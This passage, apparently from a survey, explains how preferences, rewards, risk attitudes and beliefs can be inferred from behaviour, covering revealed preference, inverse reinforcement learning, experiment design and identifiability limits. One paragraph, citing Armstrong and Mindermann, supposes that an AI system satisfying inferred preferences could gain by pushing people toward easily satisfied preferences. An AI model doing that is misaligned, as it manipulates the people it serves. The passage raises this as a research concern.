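Zadimoghaddam and Roth instead assume that utility is linear and that the shopper can buy up to one unit of each good. Such a shopper buys goods in order of value for money. If apples cost half as much as loaves and the shopper buys more apples, an apple is worth at least half a loaf. If apples later cost three quarters as much and the shopper buys more loaves, an apple is worth at most three quarters of a loaf. The observer can now predict which of the two the shopper will buy first unless the price ratio falls between those limits. Tracking the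 limits for every pair of n goods takes roughly n²/ε observations. Balcan, Daniely, Mehta and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to roughly n/ε and proved that no method can do much better. For ten goods and 5 per cent error, this reduces the number of observations from 2,000 to 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Learning without a deadline

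An infinite VC dimension means that no sample size chosen in advance is sure to be enough. The observer may still get there eventually. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study an observer who asks more and more questions and each time picks any preference in the class that fits. They prove that these choices converge to the true preference under three main conditions:

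- The questions eventually cover the whole space of options densely, including every comparison between the options used.
- Every preference in the class is locally strict, so that near any two options there are two others of which the agent strictly prefers one. This excludes the constant utility function.
- The class is closed, so that a sequence of its members can't converge to something outside it.

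If the class of candidates is not closed, preferences that fit every observed choice can converge to the wrong one. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1. A utility function that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at 1/k, and then climbs back to 1, agrees with all this person's choices among numbers above 1/k. If no question includes zero, the observer can fit each larger experiment by choosing a larger k. In the limit, zero ties with every other number. Chambers and colleagues show that in the class of all locally strict preferences, some sequence of perfect fits converges to indifference between all options, whatever the subject prefers.

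If the subject makes mistakes, the observer can pick the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate also converges, as long as the subject is more likely than not to choose the better option.

Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference. *Recovering Utility* (2023), by the same three authors, gives an example in which an observer knows the preference exactly but represents it with 1/k times the true utility plus a constant, chosen to keep the function's overall size at 1. Every such function ranks the options correctly, but as k grows, the functions approach a constant function. The paper avoids this by fixing the scale and considering bets with money payoffs, where more money in every state is never worse. A suitable series of experiments then recovers both the subject's utility of money and their beliefs, even for max-min subjects, whose theory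 has infinite VC dimension.

When the VC dimension is finite and choices are noisy, *Recovering Utility* also bounds the error after n choices. For utility functions with limited slope over options described by D numbers, the bound shrinks like n to the power −1/(2D). Halving it takes 4 times as many choices when D = 1, 64 times as many when D = 3, and about a million times as many when D = 10.

### Faster rates for noisy trajectories

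Linear rewards avoid this explosion. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies an agent with a bonus for randomising and a reward that is linear in k known features. It measures the inferred policy's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost per trajectory when the observer uses the inferred policy instead of the agent's. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n in the number of trajectories n. The new bound shrinks like 1/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

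If the true reward is in the class and actions have deterministic outcomes, the divergence is about k/(2n) for large n. With ten features and 500 recorded trips, that is 0.01. The squared error in the weights also falls like 1/n, so the error falls like 1/√n, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on that rate in this setting. When outcomes are random, the error may be larger, and nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can reach the best possible rate.

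The result requires that no combination of features leaves behaviour unchanged, a condition much like the rank condition for single choices. It still holds if the true reward is outside the class, but the estimate then converges, just as fast, to the best-fitting reward in the class, which may be as misleading as the weights fitted to the robot that avoided the toll.

### Can one prove that nothing fits?

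A record of choices may contradict a class of utility functions without anyone being able to show it in a reasonable time. Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013), in *Tractable Falsifiability*, compare this to a court that has limited time to check a plaintiff's argument that certain observations contradict a theory. They call a theory tractably falsifiable if every contradiction has a proof whose length and checking time grow at most polynomially with the amount of data.

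The theory that an agent always picks the option it ranks highest passes this test. The plaintiff only has to point to a cycle in the choices, not check all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings of 20 options. Linear utility passes too. For each choice, subtract the rejected option's features from the chosen option's. If no utility weights fit the choices, some of these differences add up to zero when multiplied by suitable positive numbers, and with k features the plaintiff never needs more than k + 1 of them.

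Now suppose the agent has two rankings and picks an option that comes top in either. If it only ever chooses between pairs, two opposite rankings explain any record of its choices. Choices from larger menus can contradict the theory, but Thomas Demuynck proved that deciding whether two rankings fit a record is NP-complete. Some contradictions therefore have no short proof, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt but nobody has ruled out. The plaintiff could hold a record that no two rankings fit and have no practical way to convince the court.

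This changes if the court can ask questions. Adi Shamir proved a theorem which implies that the court can reach the right verdict with high probability by asking the plaintiff randomly chosen questions. This holds for this theory and any other where a proposed fit is easy to check, but the plaintiff may need unlimited computing power to answer.

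## Choosing environments that separate candidate utility functions

A reward function inferred in one environment may fail in the next, but the next environment also provides new evidence. If two candidate reward functions predict different behaviour there, watching the agent rules out at least one of them. An observer who can choose environments can look for ones where the candidates' predictions differ.

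### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two causes of ambiguity. One, representational ambiguity, arises when different reward functions have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The zero and unit of the reward scale are therefore conventions, as they are for utilities that represent preferences over lotteries.

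Experimental ambiguity holds between utility functions that agree in the environments tried so far but not in all others. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, also has a smaller reward. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y is rewarding. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, y's reward must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of x's.

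The result depends on the class of candidate reward functions. If rewards can depend on transitions, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under all transition probabilities, so rearranging the maze cannot distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it while the discount factor stays the same.

### If the observer can build any environment

Amin and Singh give a procedure for an observer who can set the transition probabilities at will. Applied to the delivery robot and its 100 corners, it has two stages:

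1. Find the best and worst corners by knockout. The observer pairs up the corners and gives the robot two actions at each, staying put or jumping to the other corner of the pair. If the robot stays, its present corner is at least as good. One environment tests 50 pairs at once, so seven environments reduce 100 candidates to the best corner, and seven more find the worst.
2. Place the other corners between these two. At each one, the robot can stay for ever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst corner with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it takes the gamble, the observer raises α at that corner in the next environment, and otherwise lowers it.

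If the worst corner has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, the robot is indifferent when its current corner has reward 1 − α. Each environment halves the range of possible values, so seven are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The total is 21 environments, and it would be 35 for a city of 10,000 corners.

The number of environments grows only like log|S| + log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, because a policy contains a separate answer for each state. Asking the same questions one at a time would take almost 900 questions for the 100 corners. Using fewer environments may not reduce the amount of observation needed, because a single run shows the robot's choice only at the corners it visits, and in these environments it may never leave the first corner.

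### If the observer can only move walls

An observer can't always choose an environment's transition probabilities freely. For example, nobody can make a street lead to the far side of town with probability 0.3. For an observer with a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The observer keeps track of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far, and picks the environment that would remove the largest volume from this set in the worst case, where the agent's behaviour is as uninformative as possible.

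The greedy rule works because experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment removes at least as much volume if it is run early as it would later. Amin and Singh use this to show that the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy to do almost as well.

They tested it on simulated 10 by 10 mazes in which the experimenter chose the walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the best method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule's largest error averaged 0.27, against 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy rule needed 16 mazes to match the 0.97.

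### If someone else chooses the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in each task is θ + R, where θ is unknown and the same in every task, and R is known and specific to the task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers preferences that are harder to write down, such as not boxing in the neighbours.

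The known part of the reward fixes the scale of θ. If a person dislikes a place by 0.3, a bonus of 0.4 is enough to keep them there, but it wouldn't be enough if they disliked the place twice as much. Two versions of θ therefore lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. A learner that chooses the tasks can use such bonuses to search for the reward of every state at once. It doesn't need the knockout stage, so the number of tasks grows like log(1/ε) regardless of the number of states.

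A learner that does not choose the tasks can't be sure of finding θ. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can keep copying the person's first demonstration, so it learns nothing more but also makes no more mistakes. Amin and colleagues show that something similar holds for any series of tasks.

Their algorithm encloses the remaining candidates for θ in an ellipsoid and acts as though the centre were correct. When its policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one. This shows on which side of a plane through the centre θ must lie, so the algorithm discards the other half and draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown numbers in θ, each between −1 and 1, it makes at most

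2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For two features and ε = 0.1, that is 48, whether there are a hundred tasks or a million. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes that grows like d log(1/ε) in the worst case. The guarantee concerns the total and not the timing, so a mistake may still come after years of good performance, when an unfamiliar task finally arrives.

### Two discount factors

A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about its utility function in each environment, so two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider an entropy-regularised agent, which gets a bonus for randomising, and a reward that depends on the state and action. They prove that the behaviour of two such agents with the same reward function determines it up to a constant if the agents have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, provided the two problems differ enough.

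At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the behaviour of the robot that moves between corners X and Y fitted a reward of 4.23 for driving from X to Y if waiting at Y is worth 0, and −4.77 if waiting at Y is worth 1. A second robot with the same rewards but γ = 0 would consider only the next reward, so we could use its choices at X to distinguish between these two possibilities.

Suppose the second robot almost never drives away from X, with log odds of −4.77 for driving against waiting. The first robot waited at X half the time, so its log odds were 0. The difference of 4.77 must come from future rewards, so it equals 0.9 × (V(Y) − V(X)), and being at Y is worth 5.30 more than being at X. Once the observer knows this difference, the first robot's policy determines all four rewards up to a constant.

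To say what "differ enough" means, recall that each agent's policy leaves its reward uncertain by an averaged shaping term. The two problems differ enough if no term could be added for both agents at once except a constant. In symbols, the equation

Φ₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s' | s, a)Φ₁(s') = Φ₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s' | s, a)Φ₂(s')

must hold for all states and actions only when Φ₁ and Φ₂ are constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The observer can therefore check it before seeing any behaviour.

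If only the discount factor varies, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single agent. The chessboard streets therefore fail the condition if the robot must always move, and meet it if the robot can wait at at least one corner.

Some ambiguity remains however many agents we observe. Rolland and colleagues show that the robot's reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes something the robot cannot affect, such as the weather. The robot would deliver the same parcels whether its reward for rain was high or low. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot cannot affect the weather.

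Passing the test also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward from real data. Two agents with nearly equal discount factors behave almost alike, so small errors in estimating their policies can become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues used very different factors, 0.95 and 0.25, in a simulation with ten states and five actions. They gave their algorithm the exact policies and started it from six random points. With one policy it reproduced the behaviour but found the wrong rewards, and adding the second policy made the errors about ten times smaller.

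### Decisions under uncertainty

The gambles in Amin and Singh's procedure reveal how far apart rewards are, whereas a choice between two certain outcomes reveals only which is better. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that decisions people make under uncertainty without an experimenter also reveal how large these differences are.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Compared with the right decision, treating someone who isn't having one lowers the doctor's utility by 1, and failing to treat someone who is lowers it by 9. Treatment is then worthwhile when the probability of a heart attack is at least 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A doctor who considers the two mistakes equally bad would treat only at 50 per cent or above. If every diagnosis were certain, both doctors would treat the same patients,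 and we couldn't distinguish their utility functions from their choices, however many cases we observed.

When diagnoses are uncertain, the observer looks for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. The observer needs more cases when few fall near this threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's bound shows that 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, 738 decisions are enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

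This requires the observer to know how likely each patient was to be having a heart attack, given what the doctor saw. The method can still work if the doctor ignores some of the evidence, say everything except blood pressure and heart rate, as long as the observer knows what the doctor ignores. If the observer doesn't know this, the method needs further conditions and many more cases.

### Learning an attitude to risk

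Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, but people often care about risk as well. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) represents attitudes to risk with a separate utility function. The agent maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward over a run and U is an increasing function. The agent avoids risk if U is concave and seeks risk if U is convex. The observer knows the rewards and wants to find U.

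Without chance in the environment, U has no effect on the agent's choice, because the agent takes the plan with the largest total. With chance, observing the agent in one environment usually narrows U's values only to a range. Suppose totals run from 0 to 10, with U(0) = 0 and U(10) = 10, and the agent prefers a sure 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Then U(4) is at least 5, which rules out a risk-neutral agent, for which U(4) = 4, but leaves many other candidates.

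Changing the odds of the gamble narrows the range of possible values for U(4). If the agent switches to the gamble when the chance of winning reaches 63 per cent, then U(4) is 6.3. Finding the rest of the curve requires testing other amounts. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the agent's optimal policies in all possible environments determine U completely, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. They also show that two utility functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment may share no optimal policy in another.

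An agent like this may act differently in the same state depending on what it has already earned. For example, someone with 1,000 euros may take a gamble on 150 that they would refuse if they had nothing. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 participants how they would act in a small decision problem, 10 gave answers that depended on their earnings so far. This is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, but it doesn't show that the participants were maximising the expected value of any U.

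### The same agent in every environment

All these methods combine evidence from several environments by assuming that the same utility function and the same known behavioural model hold in each. This assumption can fail even if the agent never changes. On the wet steps, for example, the average reward for the same state and action fell in winter, although the reward for each transition stayed the same. An observer who assumes a single reward for that state and action in both seasons would be wrong.

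Data from two environments can expose such mistakes. Data from one often can't, because some reward function of states and actions always fits a single noisy policy. Two policies for the 100 corners supply 600 numbers, while a shared reward function has only 399 unknowns apart from an additive constant, so most pairs of policies fit no shared reward function.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a goal but plan over different horizons, such as doctors who differ in how soon they take patients off a ventilator. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits the experts' behavior or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may still be wrong. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any fit, so extra experts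 helped to rule out wrong discount factors.

The fastest procedure gives the least protection against changes in the robot's preferences. In Amin and Singh's second stage, each environment offers a new gamble at every corner, and some range of rewards remains consistent with whatever the robot chooses. The observer would therefore infer a precise-looking reward function even if the robot's preferences changed between environments. To detect such a change, the observer has to use extra environments to test choices that the inferred function already predicts. In favourable cases, two queries are enough to test a reward function that is already written down.

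## When the agent's rationality and beliefs are also unknown

If the delivery robot always takes the slow road by the river, it may like the river, or it may be bad at finding short cuts. An observer who doesn't know how well the robot plans has to infer that as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the unknown behavioural model as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The hypothesis class now contains pairs (p, R), and a pair fits if p(R) is the observed policy.

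### Every reward function fits

If there is no restriction on the planner, which maps reward functions to policies, every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and observed policy π, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. A robot that drives into a wall all day may therefore have the goal of delivering parcels but plan very badly.

New environments can remove experimental ambiguity when the observer knows the planner, but they don't help when the planner is unknown and unrestricted. For any reward function, some planner produces whatever the robot does in each new district. Adding known bonuses to the robot's reward doesn't help either, because whatever the original reward function was, some planner maps each new total to the behaviour that followed.

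An observer who wants to act on the robot's behalf can't hedge against this ambiguity very well. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for learners with a corrupted reward signal. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy. By the theorem, whatever policy the observer follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

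Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so if R is a candidate, −R is one too. Take the R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, by an amount D. If the observer's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it beats the worst by D − x. Under −R the best and worst policies swap places, so the observer's policy falls short of the best by D − x. Since x and D − x add up to D, the policy falls short by at least D/2 under at least one of the two rewards.

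Suppose the robot must choose between a bridge and a tunnel, one worth 1 and the other −1. Always taking the bridge could score 2 less than the better route, and tossing a coin scores 1 less on average, whichever route is better. A ring road was a safe compromise when only two candidate utility functions fitted the robot's behaviour, but it is no longer safe because some candidate assigns −1 to it and 1 to every other route.

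### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. One exact measure of how simple an object is is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. An observer with a simplicity prior gives more weight to pairs with shorter programs.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any deterministic policy and reveal nothing useful about the agent:

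- The planner ignores its input and returns the observed policy, and the reward is 0 everywhere. The agent wants nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function is the action-copying one. The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the negative of the action-copying one. The agent dislikes everything it does and does it anyway.

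Simplicity might seem to count against these pairs. Suppose the robot takes the shortest route to the depot from each of its 100 corners. A table of its actions needs 200 bits, two for each corner. Naming the depot takes only 7 bits, plus the length of a standard route-finding program. In a large city, the table would be far longer than that program.

But the three pairs don't need the table. A program for the copying reward can run the route finder with the depot as its destination and assign a reward of 1 to the action it returns. This program is only a few instructions longer than the one for the sensible pair.

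The general argument has the same structure:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy when one applies p to R. Adding that instruction to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs.
3. No pair that fits can therefore be shorter than these three by more than the length of the added instructions.

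Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, define the negated planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) fits the observed behavior whenever (p, R) does, and describing it takes only two more minus signs. The robot may want to reach the depot and be good at it, or it may want to stay away from the depot and reliably do the opposite of what it should.

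### Testing the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the difference is at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a contrived language, the program for the intended pair could be the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which the conversions above add at most c bits, for some small c.

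Even a small c can matter a lot, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so ten bits reduce it to about a thousandth. If the two minus signs added ten bits, the prior would strongly favour either the pair or its negation, depending on which one the language expresses more directly. Two hypotheses of comparable complexity can therefore have very different prior probabilities. This hardly helps the observer, though, because the preference would come from the choice of language and not from the agent's behaviour.

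The premise that the intended pair is complex is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture it and argue for it informally. They prove that the three useless pairs are never much longer than the intended one, but to conclude that a simplicity prior prefers the useless pairs, they also need the intended pair to be much longer than the useless ones.

The shortest description of the delivery robot's behaviour already consists of a destination and a route finder, so the sensible pair is roughly as simple as the useless ones. The same might be true of people if the shortest description of what they do includes their values and their ways of planning. Even then, the observer would be unable to choose between the equally simple pairs.

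Armstrong and Mindermann argue that humans are different because a reasonable pair must contain information that is not in the policy. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was preference and how much was bias, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about such judgements. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

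I find this argument suggestive but incomplete. If a thousand pairs are all reasonable, specifying one of them takes about ten extra bits, which cuts its weight by a factor of about a thousand. But the combined weight of the thousand pairs isn't reduced, and an observer might accept any of them. Disagreement among judges is evidence that several answers are acceptable, and only indirectly evidence that simplicity rules them all out.

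Other measures of simplicity don't obviously solve the problem. Counting running time penalises the copying reward, since the planner has to run the policy once for each of the four directions to find the one that scores 1. It doesn't penalise the planner that ignores its input, which runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't help, because a reward of zero everywhere is about as simple as a reward function can be. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it allows mixtures in which the agent is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

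### Assumptions about the planner

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

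Evidence from inside the agent can sometimes replace such an assumption. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one of Bob's possible hands would beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Opposite goals, combined with different beliefs, lead to the same call.

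If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if we know what its variables stand for, which is hard to determine in a human brain. We could also watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but we would have to assume that her goal stays the same and that she acts sensibly on it.

Another approach is to allow only a few kinds of irrationality. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. Because the planner and the reward function each have only a few parameters, behaviour can again be inconsistent with every candidate in the class. However, the agent may have a bias that the class doesn't include.

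One can try to learn the planner from tasks whose goals are known, instead of listing biases. If we send the robot to five addresses and it takes the river road each time, although a short cut would be faster, we can infer that it overlooks the short cut. When it later takes the river road on an unknown errand, we won't conclude that it likes rivers. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann describe the work as using a flexible planner that starts as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. They call it a promising first try, while Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges.

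The method works only if the robot plans the same way on both kinds of task and the known goals are complete. If the robot cared about the addresses and also enjoyed the view, we would mistake this second preference for a bias. No amount of data from the five deliveries would correct the mistake, because both explanations predict the same routes.

The choice between these pairs matters in practice when someone can influence the agent. Suppose a person buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One pair describes a rational buyer who wants the product, and another describes someone whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI system trying to satisfy inferred preferences could gain by pushing people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, if it gives enough weight to the first description.

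### How wrong can a fixed behavioural model be?

Most methods avoid these problems by fixing the planner in advance, usually by assuming that the agent maximises reward either exactly or Boltzmann-rationally. No such model is exactly right for humans, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate call a model robust to a given error if the reward function it infers under that error is always equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

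| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong β only |
| Bonus for randomising | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus only |
| Exact maximisation | none | none |

A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, not the ranking of policies. This holds even if the true β varies with the reward function, as when an agent concentrates harder because its goals matter more.

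The weaker standard allows much larger errors. Suppose the robot takes the best of four directions 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time, however bad they are. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 correctly identifies the best direction at every corner, but concludes that each of the others is worse by ln 2, about 0.69, even if one of them leads off a pier.

Some familiar human biases fail even the weaker standard. For example, the naive gym member buys a membership but then usually goes home, even though exercising is the better choice at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A Boltzmann observer who assumes that discount factor will infer that the member doesn't consider the results worth the effort.

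Exact maximisation tolerates no error. Suppose the agent's true reward function is R, and the observer explains its policy as optimal for another function R'. The inference is safe only if R and R' have the same optimal policies. The policy is then optimal for R too, so the agent was an exact maximiser and the model was right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the model with a bonus for randomising falls between the other two in its tolerance of error. An agent with such a bonus may favour an action that leads to many acceptable options over one with a higher return, so its most frequent action need not be the best.

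None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that this holds even when the error in the transition probabilities is arbitrarily small. On the scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 the opposite ranking, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This is because the shaping and redistribution terms no longer cancel, as when an inferred reward function is used in a new environment.

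These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a typical small error does much harm. Skalse and Abate cite simulations by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

### Beliefs and values in a single bet

An agent chooses based on what it believes the transition probabilities are, and those beliefs may be wrong. Even if the agent is perfectly rational, its beliefs and values are hard for an observer to separate, because a choice under uncertainty depends on the probability the agent assigns to each outcome multiplied by how much it values that outcome.

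Suppose someone can buy contracts that pay x euros if it rains tomorrow and y euros if it doesn't. Anna thinks the odds are even but values money twice as much when it rains, perhaps because she needs taxis. Her expected utility is

0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × y = x + 0.5y.

Ben values money equally in both cases and thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather. His expected utility is

(2/3)x + (1/3)y = (2/3)(x + 0.5y).

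Ben's formula is a positive multiple of Anna's, so they rank all contracts in the same order. Both would accept a contract that pays 1 if it rains and costs 1.90 if it doesn't. An observer could not tell them apart by their choices, however many such contracts they were offered.

The same substitution works for any probabilities. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s and u(s, x) its utility for receiving x in that state. An observer can replace p with any other distribution q that gives every state some probability, and replace u(s, x) with u(s, x)p(s)/q(s). The products of probability and utility don't change, so the choices don't either. Economists call a utility function like Anna's state-dependent. Standard theories derive unique beliefs from choices only by requiring the utility of x to be the same in every state.

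Whether that requirement is met can depend on something as arbitrary as the currency used to measure payoffs. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane show this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example where the uncertain state is the exchange rate between dollars and yen. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen, and the agent thinks the two rates are equally likely and values dollars the same at both. A payoff of 200 yen is then worth 2 dollars at the first rate and 1 at the second. An observer who assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state will infer even odds if payoffs are recorded in dollars, but odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the first rate if they are recorded in yen.

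The observer needs a different kind of evidence to separate beliefs from values. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding the preferences people would have if each state had a specified probability. If Anna and Ben were asked to imagine that rain has a probability of one half, Anna would still prefer 10 euros if it rains to 10 euros if it doesn't, and Ben would be indifferent. Someone who sees only ordinary choices can't get this evidence, just as they can't get the imaginary comparisons in Dreier's reply to Broome.

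The problem also affects the robot on the wet steps. Its reward was 5 for getting across and −20 for slipping, and it slipped one time in ten, so it took the steps for an expected reward of 2.5. A second robot that wrongly expects to slip two times in ten, and whose reward for slipping is only −7.5, also values the steps at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 7.5 = 2.5. If both robots learn that the winter rate is four in ten, the first values the steps at −5 and the second at 0. Given a detour worth −2, the first would take it and the second would still use the steps.

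### When the observer knows the utility but not the beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which the observer sees the utility that an AI system obtains from each decision and knows that the system maximises expected utility. The observer doesn't know the system's world model, which is its beliefs about what causes what. The paper also assumes that the world model is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

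In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Half of these patients recover under A and all of them recover under B, or 20 and 40 per cent of all patients respectively. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that predict the training results equally well. Under the first, treatment A would cure 20 per cent of the new patients and treatment B 80 per cent. Under the second, A would cure 80 per cent and B 40 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

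The smallest advantage B could have over A, given the data, is B's worst-case cure rate minus A's best-case cure rate. The data show how patients who already had healthy blood pressure respond, so B must cure at least 40 per cent. The other 60 per cent never had healthy blood pressure in the data, and A might cure all of them, for a total of 80 per cent. B's smallest possible advantage is therefore 40 − 80 = −40 points, so the observer can't rule out A.

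The observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative is better even in this comparison. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and patients who both had healthy blood pressure and recovered made up 80 per cent of all patients under B and 20 per cent under A. B would then cure at least 80 per cent of the new patients and A at most 30 per cent, so the system would not choose A. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the range further.

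If the system learns only that the causes of blood pressure will change, and not how, its behaviour in training does not rule anything out. Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even without any change. Bellot and colleagues prove that every pattern of behaviour is compatible with the system believing its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient's expected result would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group.

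Bellot and colleagues also consider an observer who is unsure of the utility function. The system may have learned a measure of health that differs from the one in the medical records. Without an assumption about how the two measures are related, the observer cannot rule anything out. If the system's measure agrees with the records in at least 90 per cent of the cases where they show a recovery, B's smallest possible advantage is −64 points. This bound is tighter than the −100 with no information, but looser than the −40 when the observer knows the utility.

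### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

If the delivery robot's beliefs about transitions and its discount factor are also unknown, the observer must infer 39,600 numbers for the beliefs and one for the discount factor, in addition to the 400 rewards for state-action pairs. The robot's policy still supplies only 300 numbers. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually close most of this gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from the recorded transitions.

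Many recent methods learn directly from recorded steps without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the agent expected. Suppose the robot has an old map that marks a bridge as closed, but the bridge has since reopened. Such a method would infer from the robot's detours that it dislikes the bridge, and would predict that it will keep avoiding the bridge after a map update.

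When the goal is clear, the observer can infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so one can set the reward to 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs to infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affects their chances. They found that the servers did not play optimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs.

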